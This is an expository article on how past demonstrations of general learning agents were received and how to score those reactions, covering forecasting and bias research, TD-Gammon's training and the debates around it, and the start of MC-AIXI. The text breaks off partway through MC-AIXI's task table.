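# How researchers misjudged past demonstrations of general learning agents, from TD-Gammon to AutoGPT

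## General learning agents and how to score a reaction to one

A general learning agent is a computer system that pursues a goal and learns different tasks by one method, with little built in for any single task. A chess program that its designers filled with chess knowledge does not qualify, however well it plays, but a program that learns chess and then something unrelated by the same procedure comes closer. The best-known evidence that such agents are possible comes from six systems: TD-Gammon (1992), MC-AIXI (2009 to 2011), DQN (2013 to 2015), AlphaZero (2017), GPT-3 (2020), and AutoGPT and its imitators (from 2023). Researchers, journalists and investors drew conclusions from each about what would come next, and some of those conclusions turned out to be wrong. It is hard to judge them fairly now that everyone knows what happened.

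### A small agent

A program that learns to play tic-tac-toe is an agent. Its actions are marking empty squares, and its environment is the board and the opponent. When a game ends, the program receives a reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. It tries different moves and comes to prefer those that tend to end in wins. Reinforcement learning is learning in this way from rewards alone, without being told which actions are right.

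The reward arrives only at the end, while the mistake that lost the game may have come on the second move. Most reinforcement learning programs deal with this delay through a value function, an estimate of how much reward, or what chance of winning, follows from a given situation. For tic-tac-toe a plain table will do, with one number for each position. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the others at 0.5. After a move, the program shifts the number for the old position a little way towards the number for the new one:

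V(old) ← V(old) + α [V(new) − V(old)]

Here α is a small step size. If α is 0.1 and the program moves from a position rated 0.5 to one rated 0.9, the old position's rating rises to 0.54. Over thousands of games, the final results come to influence the ratings of even the opening positions. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in TD-Gammon.

The program also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains by playing against itself, so it has an unlimited supply of games and an opponent that improves as fast as it does.

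A value function rates a position without looking ahead. Tree search chooses a move by exploring possible sequences of future moves. From an empty tic-tac-toe board there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 sequences three moves long, which a computer can run through instantly. In chess there are too many sequences to follow to the end of the game, so a program stops at some depth and uses a value function to rate the positions it reaches.

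Search only works if the program knows what each move would do. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes a learning agent, which starts out ignorant of its environment, from a planning agent, which has a near-perfect model of it and "only" has to find the best plan. A program that starts with the rules of its game already has such a model, so its success is weaker evidence about situations where nobody can write the rules down.

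Tables are practical only for small problems. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board, but backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network can replace the table with a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a chance of winning. The function has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to their targets. Because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, the network can give a sensible rating to a position that was not in its training data.

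The update rule above contains nothing specific to tic-tac-toe, so the same few lines of code can start learning another game. Reward makes this possible because it gives the agent a goal without building it in or explaining it in words. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out that building a goal into an agent limits it to that goal, while explaining the goal in words assumes that the agent already understands language. The paper considers this too strong an assumption to make about agents in general, although language models have since made it ordinary.

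"General" can describe the method or the finished product, and it is easy to see one and report the other. A general method may produce narrow programs, each trained from scratch on one game and useless at others, whereas a general trained system handles many tasks with one set of weights. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes this second, more ambitious aim. A single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, takes the task as one of its inputs, and its designers want it to do well on average across many environments and tasks, some of them potentially unseen. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* is more permissive and leaves open the possibility that a general agent is only a scheduler that assigns work to a collection of specialists.

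### What counts as a reaction

A demonstration can attract attention without changing anyone's mind. Press coverage, money and imitation by other programmers are signs of attention, while a claim about what will come next, preferably with a date, is a sign of belief. A game-playing program may make a newspaper's front page without leading any reader to conclude anything about tasks other than games. A researcher may also change the direction of a career because of a result that no newspaper covered.

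Investment falls somewhere between the two. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count capital investment as a sign that the industry believes in near-term progress, but warn that markets can be irrational. Even rational investors can back a venture with a 10% chance of success if the payoff is large enough, so heavy investment does not show that anybody thought success likely.

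Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which may speed up the predicted progress. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that chip companies felt obliged to keep. An expectation that went beyond the evidence may therefore come true partly because enough people held it, so the outcome is weak evidence that the expectation was well founded.

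To be scored at all, a belief needs some content. "This is promising" can never turn out false. Sarma and colleagues note that people mostly made their past predictions about AI timelines informally, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. It helps to break a reaction down into answers to four questions:

- Was the result real? The system may have done what its makers reported under fair conditions, or it may have had hidden help, weak opponents or a flattering test.
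- Would it improve with resources? More computing power, data or search may keep raising performance, or the method may already be near its ceiling.
- Would it transfer? The method, or the trained system itself, may or may not succeed on tasks other than those its makers showed.
- How soon? Someone can be right that a thing will happen and wrong by decades about when.

Different questions about the same demonstration can have quite different answers. The tic-tac-toe learner's result is real. Against a fixed opponent, and with a step size that shrinks properly over time, its table converges on the true chances of winning. More resources would soon stop helping, because once the table is right there is nothing left to learn. Only the update rule, not the table, transfers to other games. The demonstration gives no evidence about how soon the same rule will master backgammon. A critic who dismissed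 it as a toy and an enthusiast who saw a general method in it could both be right, and either could still be badly wrong about the timing.

Anyone who calls a reaction an overreaction or an underreaction has to say which question they are judging it on. Here, overreaction means expecting more than the evidence available at the time supported, and underreaction means expecting less. The hard part of applying this definition is determining what evidence was available at the time.

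### What an outcome can show

People tend to grade a judgement by how things turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

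Outcomes can be some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey allow judges to use them when they do not know what the decision maker knew, since a bad result is then some hint of a bad decision. They also allow it over a run of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals the share of red ones. Both cases apply to old reactions to AI, though not strongly. The reasoning behind many remarks from the 1990s is lost, and the six demonstrations are a short run and rather different from one another.

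Unlike outcome bias, which affects how people judge the quality of a decision, hindsight bias affects how likely they think the outcome was beforehand. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students about 150 words on a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then asked for the probability of each of four possible endings. Students who had not heard the ending gave a British victory 33.8%, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. Students told that the Gurkhas won gave that ending 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from students told no ending. Over 24 such comparisons, hearing an outcome raised its judged probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the ending, the gap was still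 9.2 points.

Hearing an outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated it 5.78 after hearing of a British victory and 4.11 after hearing of a Gurkha one. Similarly, the paragraph on limitations near the end of an AI paper can seem crucial if the method later stalled and routinely modest if it took off.

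It has become less clear how dependable this finding is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Registering predictions in advance made no difference to how expected the results seemed afterwards, and Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that studies have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. The bias therefore seems to be common, though not universal. The same review finds that warning people about it has no discernible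 effect, while helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. For the history of AI, that means giving more weight to dated statements from before the outcome than to what people later remembered thinking.

### Putting a number on it

When a forecaster gave a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts, and lower is better.

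Suppose that after a demonstration, one forecaster gives a 10% chance that the method will master a second game within five years, and another gives 60%. If it does, their squared-error penalties are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the sceptic scores worse. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.36.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The single case above cannot show that the sceptic was miscalibrated, because a calibrated sceptic should expect the 0.81 penalty one time in ten. If there were many such events and 10% of them happened, always saying 10% would give an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while always saying 60% would give 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34. The sceptic would then be much the better forecaster, despite scoring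 worse in the single case.

Bad misses on a minority of questions can make up most of an average Brier score. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), ten experts hired by the forecasting platform Metaculus had a mean Brier score of 0.157 on one set of questions and 0.122 on another, but their median scores were only about 0.02. The paper calls scores for topics with fewer than 20 questions "extremely noisy". Six demonstrations are well below that number, and few of the people who reacted to them gave a probability.

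The one exception is a claim that something was impossible, which a single case refutes if the thing happens. Fischhoff makes the converse point about the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Because no such war happened, an estimate of 100% was wrong, but nobody can prove that an estimate of zero, 7% or 98.6% was.

The choice of cases can mislead even a careful scorer. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and push the losers into the background. Demonstrations that led nowhere are likewise mostly forgotten. Suppose researchers publish a hundred demonstrations, a sceptic gives each a 10% chance of leading somewhere important, and ten of them do. If later writers remember only those ten, the sceptic's record consists of ten misses, despite perfect calibration. Choosing the demonstrations that caused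 the most excitement at the time biases the record in the sceptic's favour, since the highest hopes had the most room to disappoint.

### Whose reaction

The people watching these demonstrations had different jobs and looked for different things, so "experts were sceptical" is rarely a useful summary. Machine-learning academics tend to ask whether a method beats earlier ones on a test they recognise. Cognitive scientists compare it with how people learn, and notice how much less practice a person needs. Researchers and members of online forums interested in general AI look for steps towards a system that can do anything, a goal most academics regarded for years as fringe. AI safety researchers care about what a more capable successor might do, so they take even a small chance of rapid progress seriously. The press and investors supply most of the attention, and their stated beliefs are usually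 the hardest to determine.

Groups can differ even when they answer the same questions at the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular risks and others "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants in general underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more. Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting general AI, and that nobody has an empirical basis for weighting the two.

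## TD-Gammon, 1992: a backgammon program that taught itself

TD-Gammon is a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro built it at an IBM research centre, where he had already written Neurogammon, a program that learned from a database of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro could therefore compare learning from experts with learning from experience on the same game.

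Backgammon is a race between two players, who each move 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to dice rolls. The first to take all their checkers off the far end wins. A player can "hit" an opposing checker that stands alone, which sends it back to the start, and can build walls of checkers to block the opponent. If the loser has taken no checkers off, the win is called a "gammon" and counts double. Either player can also offer to double the stakes during the game.

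Tree search cannot look far ahead in backgammon because each turn has too many continuations. There are 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or about 400 continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on its value function.

### How the network learned

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gave the network 198 inputs that recorded little more than how many checkers each side had on each point. The inputs fed up to 40 hidden units, each of which took a weighted sum of the inputs and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. Four outputs covered ordinary wins and gammons for each side. The program rated the position that each legal move would produce and picked the move with the highest rating.

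The weights started at random, so at first the program moved at random. It learned by changing each weight w after each move:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate for the position at step t, and α is the step size, as in the tic-tac-toe rule. The term in brackets is the latest change in the estimate. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how strongly the estimate for position k responds to a small increase in the weight. The sum spreads the correction over all the positions so far, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly older positions lose influence.

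Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning in the third position of a game and 0.60 in the fourth, and that the gradients for one weight at the first three positions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.468, so the weight changes by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × 0.468, or about 0.0047. The higher estimate at the fourth position suggests that the earlier positions were slightly underrated, and because all three gradients are positive, the change slightly raises their ratings. The program repeats the calculation for several thousand weights.

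At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. When λ is 0, each correction reaches back only one position. When λ is 1, the rule in effect moves the estimate for every position in the game towards the final result. If each position had its own weight, as in a table, setting λ to 0 would reduce the formula to the tic-tac-toe rule.

### From the raw board to master level

Tesauro did not expect much from training one network on the whole game, and planned to use the result as a baseline for more sensible approaches. In early games, with both sides moving at random, play lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. But within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit its opponent's checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

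The best network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program about as good as the commercial programs of the day. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% against Gammontool and an expert about 75%. A similar network trained on more than 15,000 positions, each labeled with an expert's move, won only 59.4%. Over 10,000 games, the self-taught network finished exactly even with Neurogammon, despite having none of Neurogammon's hand-made inputs for expert concepts. Most researchers had believed that a game program could not play well without such inputs.

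The network played well even though its estimates of positions were typically off by about 10%, while the difference between a good move and a poor one is often 1% or less. It could still choose well because the candidate moves in a given position lead to similar boards, so the errors are similar too and mostly cancel when the moves are compared. Tesauro gives the example of two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that rates them 0.719 and 0.621 still picks the better move, although both estimates are far off. One that rates them 0.842 and 0.843 picks the worse move despite being very accurate.

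Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs to the self-taught network, and this combination became TD-Gammon 1.0. Later versions trained for longer and added a shallow tree search. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported three sets of games against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points lost | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
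| 1.0 (late 1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

These matches were short for a game with so much luck. One gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, so a single lucky roll could have turned Robertie's one-point win into a loss. The trend is encouraging, but the experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence of the program's strength.

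### Backgammon players change their openings

For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving one checker to a valuable point where the opponent had a good chance of hitting it. In 1992 Robertie, a former world champion, published an article with TD-Gammon's analysis of this choice. The analysis used rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. It favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers instead. The evidence was a little circular, since TD-Gammon also played both sides of the rollouts. But a few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play.

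The experts' opinion of the program rose as it improved. *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies* (Boyan, 1992) quotes Robertie's early view that TD-Gammon was the strongest program in existence but made "obvious technical errors". By 1995 Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against any human in a long session, partly because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of its games and called its positional judgement "far better than mine".

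Woolsey also wrote that Tesauro had built a machine that learns from experience in much the same way as people do. This claim was less well founded, because TD-Gammon needed far more games than a human to learn. The 1992 network needed 200,000 games just to reach intermediate level, which would take a person 55 years at ten games a day. Training on so many games was practical because simulating each one took very little computation.

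Tech Monitor, a trade publication, conflated two versions of the program when it reported that TD-Gammon had learned "from scratch" to beat experts. The version that learned from scratch played at an intermediate level, while the version that challenged experts used Neurogammon's hand-made inputs.

Machine-learning researchers took the result seriously from the start. Within months Boyan, a master's student at Cambridge, had written his own version, which won eight games in ten against a simple hand-written program. IBM kept TD-Gammon's weights as a trade secret but used them to help sell its OS/2 operating system. By 1995 Tesauro thought that temporal-difference methods might be "much more powerful than previously suspected" and suggested robot control and financial trading as further uses. Other researchers were already trying the method on chess, Go and Othello. Researchers were optimistic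 that the method would transfer to other problems, but they gave no dates or probabilities.

### Why it worked, and why it might not work elsewhere

Theory gave little reason to expect success. The learner's targets are its own later estimates, so errors in them can compound. For example, a value function with a single weight w might rate position A at w and position B at 2w. A always leads to B, and B always leads to a loss worth 0, so both true values are 0. An update at A moves its rating towards B's and raises w by α(2w − w). With a learning rate α of 0.1, that is a 10% increase, and 50 such updates in a row would take w from 1 to 117. An update at B cuts w by 40%. If the learner plays whole games, the cuts outweigh the increases and w shrinks to 0 as it should, but if it trains only on A, w grows without limit.

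*Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2001) summarises the mathematical results known by then. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning settles close to the best available weights if the value function is linear (a weighted sum of its inputs) and the choice of moves does not depend on the weights. TD-Gammon's value function was nonlinear and its moves changed as its weights changed, and there is no such guarantee in either case. Tesauro nevertheless found that his networks always settled down, usually at a fairly good solution.

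In 1995, Tesauro attributed much of the program's success to the dice. They push self-play into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program can settle into a terrible strategy because its opponent, the same program, never exposes the flaws. Researchers had seen this happen in checkers and Go. The dice, together with the rule that pieces only move forwards, also guarantee that even random games end, so the learner eventually receives a reward. Finally, the dice make the value function smooth. A small change on the board usually causes only a small change in the chance of winning, whereas in chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

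Backgammon can also be learned gradually. Simple rules of thumb such as "lone checkers are bad" need only a linear function of the raw board, and the networks learned these first. These rules alone made them better than a typical human beginner and gave them a good starting point for learning the exceptions.

Tesauro saw that much of this might not carry over to other problems. The value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it in chess and Go than in backgammon, so he guessed that a linear function of the raw board could play those games worse than a beginner. Games without dice would need randomness from some other source. Outside games, a learner might have no simulator to practise in. A trading program has only a limited history of prices to learn from, and a robot must first learn what its movements do. He recommended starting with problems that a computer can simulate almost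 completely.

### Chess and Go in the 1990s

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski at the Salk Institute had already tried applying Tesauro's approach directly to Go. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* describes a network much like his that learned by self-play on a small 9×9 board, with some random moves in place of dice. It needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program. The researchers did much better after building facts about Go into the network. Their new design treated a pattern of stones in much the same way wherever it appeared on the board, and it predicted who would end up owning each point instead of only the final score. With fewer than 500 weights and 3,000 training games, it beat a commercial program set to a low playing level. But it had trained against Wally and then against the commercial program, and the same network did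 worse when it learned by self-play.

Chess was harder still. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, which combined temporal-difference learning with hand-designed inputs and a second network trained on 120,000 expert games. NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, a free program researchers often used as a benchmark, when both programs searched equally deep. When GNU-Chess searched twice as deep, NeuroChess won 11 games out of 2,400.

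NeuroChess played openings especially poorly and tended to move its queen into the centre within the first few moves. Grandmasters generally put a queen there only when it is safe, so a central queen correlated with winning in their games, and NeuroChess treated the queen's position as the cause. More self-play fixed this but made training far slower. Thrun doubted that this kind of learning would ever produce good openings, because information has to travel back from the end of the game and some of it is lost at each step.

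KnightCap, a program built by Baxter and colleagues, achieved the best chess result of the period. In three days and 308 games on an internet chess server, its rating rose from 1650, an average club level, to 2150, about the level of a human master. Unlike TD-Gammon, it used a linear value function with hand-made inputs, relied on deep tree search, learned by playing against people and other programs, and started with sensible values for the pieces. When every weight started at the value of a pawn instead, the rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in over 1,000 games. A copy that learned by self-play for 600 games scored 11% against the version that had learned online.

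Baxter and colleagues wrote of a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated the backgammon result in other board games. They also suggested that backgammon was easy partly because people cannot look far ahead in it either, so a program that barely searches has no great disadvantage against them.

### Was it the method or the game?

In 1996, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University argued that researchers had been crediting the wrong thing. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, attributed the success to the game of backgammon and to self-play, and not to temporal-difference learning. To test this, they took a network like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and trained it by about the crudest method available, known as hill-climbing:

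1. Start with a "champion" network whose weights are all zero.
2. Make a "challenger" by adding a little random noise to every weight.
3. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, using the same dice for both games in a pair but swapping who goes first.
4. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.
5. Repeat, and later raise the bar to five wins out of six and then seven out of eight.

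In Pollack and Blair's first attempt, the challenger replaced the champion outright, so good networks kept losing their place to lucky ones. They called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months. With the 5% steps, the champion improved for 100,000 rounds. It eventually won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best player reached about 45%. They judged this roughly as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks and concluded that his learning method was "non-essential", though they did not claim to match the later TD-Gammon.

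Two years later, in a longer version titled *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) conceded that temporal-difference learning had provided "some advantage" but still held that it was not essential. They had tried to repeat their result ten times. With the original schedule for changing the winning requirement, only one run produced a competitive player. When they tied the changes to the challengers' success rate instead, all ten did.

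They also rolled out positions from their best network's games and found that each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' checkers were still in contact. Almost every move therefore had consequences the network could learn from, whereas in many other tasks an early blunder decides the outcome. Networks also learned faster through self-play than by training against a fixed opponent, whether weak or strong.

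The claim that the two methods were equally good had a weak point. Tesauro had measured his 1992 networks against Gammontool and Neurogammon, which Pollack and Blair could not obtain, and nobody had tested those networks against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, did so, with 10,000 games for each network:

| Learning method | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
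|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference | 40 | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing | 20 | 40% typically, 45% at best |

The fair comparison is between the two networks with 20 hidden units, where temporal-difference learning scored 11 to 16 percentage points higher. Tesauro estimated that this was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in backgammon tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41%. The weights in his network had stayed very small, and a network with tiny weights behaves like a linear function. Pubeval is built from linear functions, so a network that learned anything beyond them should beat it. He suspected that hill-climbing had found only the simple part of backgammon, though he did not claim to know why.

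Tesauro was right on the narrow question. His method produced much stronger players than hill-climbing did, and the 1996 paper had called it non-essential without comparing the two directly. But Pollack and Blair's broader point still holds. Hill-climbing is a crude method, yet it started from nothing and won 40% of its games against a respectable program, which it would surely not have managed in chess. Tesauro himself called it surprising that hill-climbing worked at all, and he had already given the dice much of the credit for TD-Gammon's success. Later work added some support for Pollack and Blair's side. *GP-Gammon* (2005) describes backgammon programs that researchers evolved with genetic programming, and the best of them won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, which is about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks.

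### The four questions

The result was real. Boyan reproduced the 1992 experiment within months, and two commercial programs that followed TD-Gammon's approach, JellyFish and Snowie, also reached world class. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets*, a 2002 paper on TD-Gammon, reports that the program with a shallow search was better than the best human players, and that at least two other neural-network programs also appeared to be superhuman. But TD-Gammon reached only an intermediate level when it learned from the raw board alone, and it also needed hand-made inputs to master the game.

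Increasing TD-Gammon's hidden units from 10 to 40, with more training games to match, raised its win rate against Pubeval by almost ten percentage points. Deeper search also helped. These results were evidence that performance improved with resources, though over a narrow range. Computing time grew with the square of the number of weights, so a network ten times larger would have needed a hundred times as long, or about four years on the 1992 workstation.

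Opinion about how well TD-Gammon's approach would transfer to other problems was wrong in both directions. In the 1990s, the full combination of self-play, a neural network and very little search did not carry over to chess or Go, and the most successful attempts changed at least one of those parts. Expecting quick success in those games after 1995 was an overreaction, because Tesauro had published good reasons for doubt. But concluding that the approach only suited backgammon would have been an underreaction, since reinforcement learning with neural networks later worked on video games (DQN, 2013 to 2015) and self-play succeeded in chess and Go (AlphaZero, 2017).

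Hardly anyone predicted how soon the method would succeed in other games. In January 2001 Jay Scott, who kept a web survey of game-learning programs, wrote in *the neural net backgammon programs* that attempts in other games had so far been "discouraging", but that he was confident the method would succeed elsewhere with more effort. He was right, though he gave no date, and AlphaZero came 25 years after Tesauro's first paper.

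## MC-AIXI, 2009 to 2011: a theory of universal intelligence plays a small Pac-Man

Unlike TD-Gammon, which worked before anyone could fully explain why, AIXI began as a theory. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of the best possible learning agent, but no computer can run it. He later developed MC-AIXI, a program that approximates it, with Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, William Uther and David Silver. Between 2009 and 2011, MC-AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game, a simplified Pac-Man and six other small tasks, starting each one without the rules.

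### The best possible agent

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what sort of environment it is in, so it starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate. It discards the programs that contradict its experience so far and weights the rest by simplicity. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then chooses its action by this rule:

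aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ 2⁻ᴸ

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit the past and would produce a particular future, which gives that future's plausibility. The bracket is the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead. Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the sum after it averages over the observations and rewards that might come next.

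Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Action A earns 1 if the shorter program is right, action B earns 10 if the longer one is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. A earns 8/9 on average and B earns 10/9, so an agent looking one step ahead picks B. If B then earns nothing, AIXI drops the longer program because it predicted a reward of 10.

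Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions improve quickly. If the shortest description of the true environment is K bits long, the expected squared errors of the predictions add up to at most K ln 2. For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

Nobody can compute AIXI's choices exactly. There are infinitely many programs to check, and some run forever without producing an answer, which no general procedure can detect in advance. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning a computer could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, but with no way to confirm that it had. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step.

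### Context trees and sampled futures

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both parts of AIXI with approximations that a workstation could run. Their program writes its history as a string of 0s and 1s and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones, using a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. In one small example, if the last bit was a 1, the next bit has a 0.1 chance of being a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the chance is 0.3 when the bit before it was a 1 and 0.5 when the bit before it was a 0. After 1110, the chance of a 1 is therefore 0.3.

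The program learns these chances by counting. If a context has preceded *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated chance of another 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 3.5/4, or 0.875. Because the right tree is unknown, the program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives simpler trees more weight, much as AIXI favours shorter programs. With a maximum depth of 3, a tree that ignores the past starts with a weight of 1/2, and the small tree above with 1/32.

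There are 26 possible trees up to depth 3, 677 up to depth 4 and 458,330 up to depth 5, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. The program avoids going through them one by one by using context tree weighting, a technique from data compression. The trees overlap, so a single large tree can hold the counts for all of them. At each branching point, the program computes

P = ½ P(stop here) + ½ P(0 branch) × P(1 branch)

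where each P is the probability that one option gives to the bits seen so far. A new bit changes the counts along only one path, so the work grows in proportion to the depth. The cost of this shortcut is generality. AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment, while MC-AIXI can learn only those where a limited stretch of recent history is enough to make good predictions.

For planning, MC-AIXI runs simulations inside its learned model, using a form of tree search that had recently done well in computer Go. Each simulation starts from the present, tries an action, samples an observation and a reward from the model's predictions, and continues for a fixed number of steps. The program keeps the average reward that followed each action. If it has visited a situation N times and tried an action there n times, it gives that action a score of

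average reward + C √(ln N / n)

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries the action with the highest score next. With C set to 1, an action that averaged 0.6 over 90 tries scores 0.83, while one that averaged 0.5 over 10 tries scores 1.18, so the program tries the less familiar one. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it simulates random actions. When its time runs out, it takes the real action with the best average.

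AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because learning something can raise its expected future reward. But MC-AIXI looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, and exploration rarely increases reward that soon. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random part of the time. They chose the rate of random actions, the depth of the trees and the number of steps it looked ahead separately for each task.

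### The nine tasks

Most of the tasks were standard test problems whose best strategy is easy to compute for anyone who knows the rules. MC-AIXI had to learn the rules as well. On eight of the nine it came close to the best possible score, at these costs:

| Task | What the agent does | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Finds a rewarding cell in a row of four without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
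| Cheese maze | Finds cheese while sensing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listens at two doors, then opens the one without a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | Does the same, but must stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Finds one corner without seeing where it is | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Plays an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
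| Rock-paper-scissors | Plays an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Plays three-card poker against a perfect opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

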